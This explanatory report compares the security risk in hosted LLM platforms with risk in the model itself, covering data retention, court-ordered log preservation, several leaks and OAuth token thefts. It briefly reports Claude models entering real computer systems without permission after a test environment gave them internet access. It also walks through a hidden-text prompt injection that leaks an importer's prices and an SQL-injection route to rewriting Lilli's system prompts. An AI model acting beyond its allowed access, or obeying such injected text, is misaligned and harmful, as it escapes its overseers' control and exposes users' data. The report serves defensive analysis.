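# Security risk in centralised LLM platforms compared with risk in the model itself

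## What is an LLM platform, what is the model layer, and how can their risks be compared?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how words tend to follow one another. It answers a written request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and hardly any of their users run the model themselves. Training and serving an LLM takes special chips, data and engineers that few organisations have, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Models to Services*. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore run the models on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet.

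These companies have built systems around the model that keep old conversations, issue and store keys, and connect the assistant to customers' mail, files and code. Some security specialists think the greater danger is concentrating other people's data and access in a few places. Others worry more about the model, which someone could steal or use to cause harm, and which could act in ways nobody intended. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the parts of a hosted service, and a single request passes through nearly all of them.

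### The path of a request

An employee of a furniture importer might type, "Compare this month's supplier quotes in my mailbox with last year's, and draw me a chart."

A user has to log in before typing anything. The account system stores the user's name, e-mail address, perhaps payment details, and the record that keeps the user signed in. An attacker with the user's login can see everything the user can. Software that uses the model sends its requests through an application programming interface (API). Instead of logging in, it sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense.

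The request then reaches the gateway, which checks the caller, applies usage limits and content rules, and counts tokens for billing. Anyone who controls the gateway could read every prompt and answer that passes through it. An intermediary (a reseller, router or wrapper application that passes requests on to a model run by someone else) could do the same. Zhou and colleagues add that an intermediary can secretly substitute a cheaper model or overstate the token count, and a customer who sees only single answers cannot detect this.

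Next the service assembles the text the model will read: the developer's standing instructions, the new question, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files, and often a "memory" of notes about the user kept between conversations. An attacker who can read this store gets months of a person's questions. One who can write to it may do more harm, because a planted note can steer future conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, analyses a real attack of that kind on ChatGPT.

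The quotes are in the mailbox, so the assistant needs a connector, which lets it read from or act in another system. The connector uses an access token, which lets software use an account within set permissions and without the password. Anyone who steals the token can reach the mailbox directly, including messages the employee never showed the assistant.

The service runs the code that draws the chart in a tool sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems. The sandbox contains working copies of the quotes and any credentials that someone left there. If the isolation fails, the sandbox becomes a way into other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access, after which they got into real computer systems without permission.

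The inference server produces the answer by loading the model and running it on the assembled text (inference means running a trained model on a request). The server processes several customers' requests together and stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute the same opening twice. An intruder with full control of the server could read the prompts being processed and copy the model. An ordinary customer may be able to test guesses about what another customer has typed, because a prompt that begins like a recently stored one gets a faster response. Zhou and colleagues report an audit by Gu and others, who examined 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024, detected such storage at 8 of them, and found that 7 of the 8 shared it across users.

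That server holds the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's involvement, filters or monitoring. The weights do not contain the importer's mail, but they can contain passages that the model memorised from its training data. This matters more when a customer has paid for extra training on its own documents.

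Finally, the service writes a log. In one case, researchers from the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a company that resells access to many models. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the chat logs there recorded prompts, replies, the model used, the cost and the time, along with names, birth dates and addresses that users had supplied. A log can give an attacker a second copy of the stored conversations, sometimes with weaker protection than the first.

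### The two layers

The platform layer is everything that a hosted service puts around a model: accounts, stored conversations, keys, connectors, tool sandboxes, logs and servers. The model layer is the trained weights and the behaviour that follows from them, including what the model memorised and what it outputs. Other writers make much the same distinction. Red Hat, a software company, separates an LLM from an "LLM system". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts even the human operators as part of the system. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses the example of a hospital assistant, in which the model is one component alongside a web application, a store of patient records, an orchestrator that plans and carries out tool calls, and outside services.

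Counting components like that can mislead. Red Hat argues that a model has a small attack surface because its input is the only point of contact, and advises analysts to look at the whole system. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls the model the "primary attack surface" of an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks with tools. These claims can both be true, because nearly everything in the system passes through the model's one input, and Red Hat concedes that nobody can fully stop hostile text from influencing a model.

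The boundary between the two layers is also disputed in places. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A classifier belongs to the platform layer and a refusal trained into the weights belongs to the model layer, although a user whose request is refused can't tell which was responsible. The layers can also be divided more finely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) assigns the same weights to two layers because attackers approach them in two ways, and presents its scheme as a tool for placing security controls. Some secrets fit neither layer well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers know-how about building models, which is spread across source code, documents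 and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation.

Security engineers sort harm to either layer into three types. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and it fails when a log leaks or someone copies the weights. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as they should be, and a planted memory or poisoned training data breaks it. Availability means that the service works when people need it.

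Zhou and colleagues split these headings into six goals and sorted 120 studies of hosted models by goal. Of these studies, 44.2% examined whether the model behaves as its provider and users intend, and 38.3% examined the confidentiality of user and training data. Only 13.3% covered accountability, availability and cost, or whether customers get the model they pay for. The real share of work on behaviour is probably higher, because Zhou and colleagues only sampled that literature but tried to collect the rest in full. These figures reflect what researchers find interesting or easy to test, so they can't be used to judge where customers lose most.

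### The case against the platform and the case against the model

In TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional*, a director of threat intelligence at LastPass, which makes a password manager, argues that AI companies resemble cloud providers because they store an enormous amount of customer data. State-backed and other attackers turned to cloud providers in the late 2010s because one break-in could expose many customers, and the director expects the same to happen to an AI company. The director grants that the leading firms have excellent security, but says they have to stop every attack to prevent a breach. The large breach is a forecast, and the article was prompted by a fairly small one at an analytics supplier, which exposed names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers.

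In *AI Integration Security*, Emma Stevens emphasises access more than stored data. An assistant inherits permissions from every system it connects to, so an attacker who takes it over can reach those systems without slowly moving from one to the next. Her employer, Bitsight, sells tools for monitoring this kind of exposure, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

In an early study, *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined the plugins that outside developers had begun to offer for ChatGPT. They assumed that users, plugins and the platform cannot trust one another, listed what each could do to the others, and checked the list against 268 plugins in OpenAI's store in June 2023. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, and tried out the suspicious ones. They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help somebody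 take over a user's account with another service, and 6 that could take control of the ChatGPT session. One plugin for managing servers asked users for their passwords or private keys. Another, which turned conversations into PDF files, sent its developer a conversation containing login details during the test.

These are counts of what plugins were able to do. Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks and did not claim that the developers meant harm; a careless design would look the same. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and asked them to report problems with the core model, such as ignored instructions, to a different forum. OpenAI was already separating platform problems from model problems, but one of the plugins shows how hard that can be. Its description told ChatGPT always to answer in English, and ChatGPT did so for the whole session, even when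 the user wrote in another language and never called on the plugin. The instruction came in through the platform, but it took effect because the model followed it.

The opposing case begins with the weights, which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they condense the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. A thief can use the model without repeating that work, given enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent "almost half" of his time protecting the weights file. He was less concerned about losing intellectual property than about a powerful technology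 falling into the wrong hands.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Reuters said it could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, says much the same on the record in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures would not stop the most capable state-backed attackers.

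William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, disputed the premise in the same 2023 VentureBeat article. He said that capable weights were already circulating freely and that nobody could stop them. Clinton agreed that the open models available at the time were not his main concern.

The two camps also worry about different victims. A platform leak harms the platform's customers, while a dangerous model outside its developer's control may be most likely to harm people who have never used it. Heather Frase of Georgetown University made this point about open weights to VentureBeat. A company choosing a supplier and a government worried about weapons can therefore both be right to rank the risks in opposite order, even if they agree on the facts.

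### Comparing the risks

Risk here means the chance that something happens in a given period, multiplied by the damage if it does. In an invented example, a leak of stored conversations has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost $20 million, while a theft of model weights has a 0.1% chance and would cost $2 billion. Both risks come to $2 million a year. If the chance of theft were 1% instead, its risk would be ten times that of the leak, and there may be no record of past thefts good enough to settle which estimate is right. Much of the dispute depends on such guesses about rare events.

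Expected loss does not reflect whether losses happen at the same time. A thousand firms that each lose a little in different years can have the same expected loss as a thousand firms that all lose it on one morning because they share a provider. The second kind of harm is called correlated loss. It needs separate treatment because insurers, repair teams and substitute services can cope with scattered failures far more easily than with simultaneous ones.

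Incidents can improve guesses about risk, but analysts must first decide whether to count each one against the platform or the model. It helps to ask which layer held the affected asset, which contained the flaw, and which received the fix.

In one possible attack on the furniture importer, a swindler sends a quote with hidden instructions, written in white text on a white background. They tell the assistant to add the other suppliers' prices to a web address and load an image from it. The assistant complies, and the swindler reads the prices on his own server. This is a prompt injection, text that a model follows as an instruction against the user's interest. The prices were in the mailbox behind the connector, which is in the platform layer, so classifying by asset makes this a platform failure. Classifying by flaw can make it a model failure, because the model followed instructions in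 untrusted text, although the application arguably should not have loaded images from unknown addresses either. The provider responds by blocking such images, which is a platform fix.

When weights are stolen, the asset is in the model layer but the flaw is usually in ordinary computer security. A milder real case followed the same pattern in 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models, including the very capable Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or reached customer data. The contractors gained use of the models through a failure in access control, which Anthropic then fixed.

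Of the three answers, where the fix was made is probably the weakest evidence, because companies fix whatever they can fix quickly. Researchers also disagree about which layer a fix should go into. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it, on the ground that persistent attackers have always got past defences inside the model. But in *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for prompt injection, neither of the two outside controls lowered the attackers' success rate by a clearly measurable amount, while a model trained to resist injected instructions did measurably better. This finding covers only the versions of the controls built for *INFUSE*, so better ones may still work.

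## What do hosted platforms store, and how has it been exposed?

ChatGPT keeps a conversation until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, the company then erases it from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise or the company has removed the details that identify the user.

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete everything that came out of it. A file saved to the user's ChatGPT library must be deleted separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and so may a "memory" that ChatGPT wrote from the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. It may also keep a "temporary" chat, which doesn't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary Chat FAQ*. If the furniture importer's employee disconnects the mailbox, ChatGPT can't read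 new mail, but the supplier quotes it has already fetched stay in the conversation.

The ChatGPT app for Mac also kept a copy of conversations on the user's computer. Fortune (2024) reported that these copies were unencrypted until July 2024, when an engineer publicly pointed this out and OpenAI fixed it.

Businesses have more control over how long their data is kept. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu accounts decide how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Some API customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI promises to log nothing.

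Anthropic's basic retention periods are similar. It erases deleted consumer chats from its storage within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. AI News' *Anthropic Privacy Update* reports that consumers who let Anthropic train models on their conversations also agree to let it store those conversations for up to five years. Anthropic normally keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days but may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, according to its page *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

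Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required that all prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic says this is for safety work, which includes reviewing the retained data. Concern about risk in the model has therefore increased the amount of customer data held on platforms.

### The New York Times order

A court order can override these periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

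The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. People on those plans could still delete chats from their view, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. The order did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers. It also had no effect on API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their prompts.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended as of 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains the news organisations had named. OpenAI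 describes the remaining store as limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can open.

The news organisations also demanded users' chats. They first sought 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and in July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI, which holds tens of billions of logs, offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, then later tried to narrow it to chats that matched search terms. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, and that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order were enough to guard their privacy.

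OpenAI complied, with controls meant to stop the plaintiffs from copying irrelevant material. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the plaintiffs have since asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting logs. In its reply that August, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

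Strangers gained access, without a break-in, to millions of conversations written by people who had no part in the lawsuit. Removing names lowers the risk to those people, but the details in a chat can still identify who wrote it. The order also increased the amount of stored data that could be stolen. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that keeping logs for longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach. OpenAI was fighting the plaintiffs' demands and had an obvious interest in saying this, but the point is hard to dispute because chats that have been permanently erased can't be stolen.

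### Six exposures

Reports of leaks often fail to distinguish between data that an outsider could have reached, data that an outsider looked at, and data that an outsider copied. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary on one of these cases, makes this criticism, which also applies to most of the others. Only one of the six incidents here certainly involved a hostile outsider taking the data.

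One exposure came from a break-in at Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website for API customers. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) traces the break-in to a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel detected the message on 8 November 2025, and the attacker exported OpenAI's data the next day. Mixpanel didn't give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November, so OpenAI's customers had no warning for more than two weeks. Kurt Knutsson, a technology columnist at Fox News, notes that the stolen organisation IDs would make a fake billing message much more convincing.

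The attacker who stole data from Mixpanel got no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI first described the victims as API users, then added in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API website. OpenAI found no effect on systems outside Mixpanel and stopped using the company.

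In the oldest case, from March 2023, ChatGPT accidentally showed people one another's data. Its servers kept recently used account information in a fast temporary store called a cache, and requests to the cache travelled over shared connections. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data happened to be of the type requested, ChatGPT displayed it.

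The flaw was in an open-source library, but it caused the incident on 20 March because a change OpenAI made to its server produced many more cancelled requests. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* says that the bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few of them had their details seen, because a stranger had to open a misdirected e-mail or visit the subscription page during those hours. The incident also suggests that an account's billing data includes a name, an e-mail address, a payment address, and a card's type, expiry date and last four digits.

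Researchers found the other four. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, examined about 30 internet addresses belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could query from a web browser without a password. The logs inside contained users' chats in plain text and API keys, which an attacker could also misuse. Wiz listed the tables and looked at the logs but ran no queries more intrusive than that. DeepSeek promptly closed the database.

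Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer, Codeway, stored users' conversations in Firebase, Google's storage service for app developers. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a set-up mistake let practically anyone register as an authorised user and open the storage. A researcher who goes by Harry said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He copied and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. Some had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or wanted help with a suicide note. Exposing such conversations would harm users even if they contained no card numbers. Codeway fixed the problem within hours, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

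The McKinsey case is harder to assess. The consulting firm built an assistant called Lilli for its staff, and on 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, attacked it with an automated agent. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes more than 200 points at which other software could send Lilli a request, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database. Lilli's code handled the search terms safely but pasted the names of the data fields directly into the database command, so the agent could replace a field name with its own instructions and the database would run them. This very old kind of flaw is called SQL injection. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and $20 of tokens.

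CodeWall says the agent gained full read and write access to the database, which contained 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. But CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and it is unclear whether the agent retrieved the messages or only counted them. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the database held only the names of the 728,000 files CodeWall listed, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "never at risk". The Wharton School's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) nevertheless reports that the agent could reach 728,000 confidential files.

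McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. CodeWall's main claim was about what an attacker could have reached, so this finding doesn't contradict it. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the incident is described, since CodeWall was looking for customers and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

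The power to change the database may matter more than the number of messages it held. The database also stored Lilli's standing instructions, or system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten them so that Lilli gave thousands of consultants bad advice or ignored its safety rules. CodeWall says such a change would leave no log trail. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* calls this too absolute, since some companies log database changes, but accepts that many have never planned for the threat.

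Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the reseller 302.ai left 22.72 terabytes of data in an open storage area, but nearly all of it was images, video and audio. Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, although about 26,000 archive files also contained conversations. Some of the logs came from business customers, including a sex doll maker that used the service for customer support. Cybernews found the storage on 2 August 2026, told the company on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September. It has no evidence that criminals found the storage first. TechRadar notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the files had been open before August.

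| Incident | Cause | Data exposed | People affected | Known access or misuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Bug in an open-source library | Chat titles, possibly first messages, names, addresses, partial card details | Up to 1.2% of Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window, for payment data | Some users saw strangers' chat titles; no misuse reported | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database without a password | Over 1 million log lines, including chats and API keys | No figure | Wiz viewed the logs; no misuse reported | Wiz |
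| Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025 | Fraudulent text message to a supplier | Names, e-mail addresses, rough locations, browser details, account IDs | Some API users and a few ChatGPT users; no total | Attacker exported the data; no later misuse reported | OpenAI |
| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | Wrong settings in Firebase | 300 million messages, by the researcher's count | Over 25 million | Researcher copied 1 million messages; no misuse reported | 404 Media |
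| Lilli, February 2026 | Missing login checks and SQL injection | 46.5 million messages, file names and system prompts, by CodeWall's count | 57,000 accounts | CodeWall's agent got in; McKinsey found no evidence of access to client data | CodeWall, McKinsey |
| 302.ai, August 2026 | Publicly open storage | 17.6 million files, including 144,000 chat logs | No figure | Cybernews viewed files; no evidence of other access | Cybernews |

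### Where the large exposures happened

Careless storage setup at wrappers and intermediaries accounts for some of the big leaks, including the largest one in the table and the 302.ai case, but not all of them. DeepSeek makes its own models, and its mistake was just as elementary. Lilli is an in-house tool that draws partly on outside AI services, and its main flaw was in its code, not its storage setup.

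A further case, from early 2026, doesn't fit either, because Sears Home Services, an appliance repair business, was talking to its own customers and wasn't really an intermediary. Wharton describes how the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three of the company's databases with no passwords or encryption. They held 3.7 million transcripts of chats with its AI assistants and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which included household noise captured after the call ended.

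These incidents are more alike in their causes than in the types of company involved. The causes were open databases, missing login checks and SQL injection, which all existed long before LLMs, and none required an attacker to trick a model. Wiz concludes that the immediate dangers of AI applications come from the infrastructure around them. Wiz sells protection for that infrastructure, but these incidents support its conclusion.

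They support it partly because of how people find such leaks. A researcher can scan the internet for open databases with little effort, and Harry built a tool that does this for apps. According to Malwarebytes, it reportedly found the same Firebase problem in 103 of the 200 iOS apps he scanned. That shows the mistake is common, but without knowing how he picked the 200 apps, nobody can estimate a rate for AI apps in general from this result. Such a scan would also miss a patient intruder inside a well-defended company. There are also many more wrappers than leading providers, so wrappers would produce more leaks even if each were as careful as OpenAI.

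The leading providers also store far more data. OpenAI has tens of billions of logs, more than thirty times the number of messages that Chat & Ask AI exposed, and a log may contain several messages. One theft from OpenAI could be worse than every incident in the table, so the LastPass director's forecast is worth taking seriously.

None of these cases involved a thief taking stored chats in bulk from a leading provider, but attackers have got into such companies' systems. On 31 March 2026, a process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI, though OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained it. Earlier, a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology.

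The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Privacy laws in many places would require a company to tell customers about stolen chats, but only if it noticed the theft. Companies can also keep quiet about other intrusions for a long time. In April 2023, according to Fortune, OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion into its messaging systems. The public learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024.

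## What can an attacker reach with a stolen key or integration token?

An attacker who steals stored conversations gets whatever people typed into one service. Hosted services also hold credentials for other systems, and an attacker who steals those can use them to access those systems. What the attacker can reach there depends on the access customers gave the service.

### How a connector gets in without a password

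Suppose the furniture importer's employee clicks a button in the assistant to connect the mailbox. Most services handle this with a standard called OAuth. The assistant sends the employee's browser to the mail provider's login page. The employee enters the password there, along with a second factor such as a code from a phone if the account requires one, so the assistant never sees the password. The mail provider then lists the permissions the assistant wants, perhaps to read every message and send new ones. Once the employee agrees, the provider passes a short-lived code to the assistant's server, which exchanges it for an access token.

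From then on, the server attaches the token to each request for mail. The mail provider checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the request. It doesn't ask for the password or second factor again, because the assistant may fetch mail when the employee isn't there to enter them. Most such tokens work for whoever presents them, so a thief with a copy can make the same requests.

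An access token often expires within hours. To spare the employee another login, the mail provider usually issues a refresh token too, which the server can exchange for new access tokens for months, or until somebody revokes it, if anybody does. In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the sales software firm Salesloft to reach the security company SpyCloud, which was no longer a Salesloft customer. Trend Micro's *Domino Effect* infers that nobody had properly cancelled SpyCloud's token when the contract ended.

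A developer generates an API key on the model provider's website and copies it into a program. Keys commonly have no expiry date. A stolen key normally gives access only to the owner's account with that provider. According to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers bill at intervals and set no limit on use, to avoid interrupting customers' work. The owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

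### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to possible customers. It connects to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used Drift's tokens to copy these records from many companies.

The attacker started in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, and had access to it from March to June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also took secrets that developers had stored in their software's settings, then entered the Amazon cloud account that Drift ran on and obtained the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' integrations.

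In September CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, or from there into the Amazon account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) blames Salesloft for managing the secrets for its Amazon systems in GitHub, which let anyone who controlled its GitHub account enter those systems. Mandiant's finding about stolen secrets fits that explanation.

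Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to access Salesforce and export data from one customer after another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the commands. The attacker counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieved user details and up to 10,000 cases in one request.

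After exporting the customer records, the attacker searched them for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker was mainly after credentials. Support cases are a good place to look because people paste keys and passwords into them when they ask for help. Each working key could give the attacker access to a system that had never been connected to Drift.

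Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is an estimate of how many the attacker could have reached, although *Domino Effect* and other accounts treat it as a count of victims. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the theft affected them. Several of those named in *Domino Effect* sell security products, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The real number of victims is probably well above 22, since a company may prefer not to announce that someone copied its sales contacts.

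On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Customers had to log in and approve the connection again. Salesloft first said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail feature to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The attacker could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

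Salesloft cancelled the OAuth connections centrally by replacing the client keys that Drift used to identify itself to other services, which made all the affected tokens useless. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key, so they each had to revoke the old key at that service and create a new one.

The clean-up also disrupted companies that may have lost no data. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesforce had also cut off Salesloft's main product as a precaution, so sales teams using it could not exchange records with Salesforce for a time. Mandiant found evidence of only limited reconnaissance in that product.

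Okta, which sells login systems, was also a target, but it had set its Salesforce account to accept the token only from approved internet addresses, so the attacker's attempt from a different address failed. Customers could have seen that something was wrong by checking where requests came from, because Salesloft publishes the addresses that Drift's genuine traffic comes from, and many of the attacker's addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. *Domino Effect* argues that such thefts are hard to spot because an AI tool normally reads large amounts of data, which may be true for a customer who looks only at the amounts.

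### Later thefts of stored credentials

In March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a code library that lets a program call many companies' models. The attack affected Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models. Trend Micro (2026) describes it as part of a wider pattern that year of attackers targeting the credentials that software developers store.

A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, followed the same pattern. It began when an employee signed in to Context.ai, an AI assistant, with his work Google account and gave it full read access to his Google Drive, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover*. Around March 2026, an attacker broke into Context.ai's Amazon cloud account and stole the OAuth tokens of its consumer users, including this employee's.

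With that token the attacker got into the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and began listing customers' environment variables, where developers often keep keys and passwords. Trend Micro marks all these steps as confirmed, citing bulletins from the two companies. Someone later offered a Vercel database for $2 million on a criminal forum, but Trend Micro treats the seller's claims as unverified. According to one Vercel customer, OpenAI warned it on 10 April, before Vercel disclosed the breach, that one of its API keys had leaked. If the key came from Vercel, the attack through Context.ai had by then reached a Vercel customer that may never have heard of Context.ai.

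OpenCode, which makes a programming assistant, ran a service called Console, meant to keep keys safer. A team stored its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys there once, and Console used them on the team's behalf, so individual programmers never had to hold a copy. On 16 October 2026 an attacker gained access. OpenCode e-mailed users about unauthorised access to "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and told them that keys "may have been exposed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers.

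Affected users reported charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag (2026). OpenCode linked the incident to a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another. If that is right, the attacker wanted outputs from the providers' models and charged them to OpenCode's customers. OpenCode has not disclosed how the attacker got in.

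Unit 42 recommends a central gateway for keys, a product its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells. The advice is reasonable, because a key that isn't on a programmer's computer can't be stolen from it. Console had the same advantage, but it also gave the attacker many teams' keys in one place.

### One login at a time

Other thieves collect AI logins from individual computers using infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other data from a browser. IBM's X-Force team found that infostealers had taken 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025 (Hurley, *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*). ChatGPT reportedly had about 800 million weekly users, so even if every credential still worked and belonged to a different person, fewer than four in every 10,000 users would be affected.

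IBM told Hurley that the volume was consistent with the year before. Nick Hyatt, an analyst at the security company GuidePoint, had seen no infostealers aimed at LLM services, so infostealers probably took most of these logins along with everything else in the browser. IBM could not count the logins for several rival chatbots, because people use general accounts to sign in to them, and the stolen data doesn't show whether an account's owner uses the chatbot.

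A stolen login gives an intruder access to one person's stored chats. Ryan Anschutz of IBM says the intruder can watch what a company is trying to develop. If the victim has connected other systems to the chatbot, the intruder may be able to reach those systems too.

After a login, the browser keeps a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token can skip both the password and the second factor. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) of Okta analysed data released on Telegram from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Kirk found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of valid API keys.

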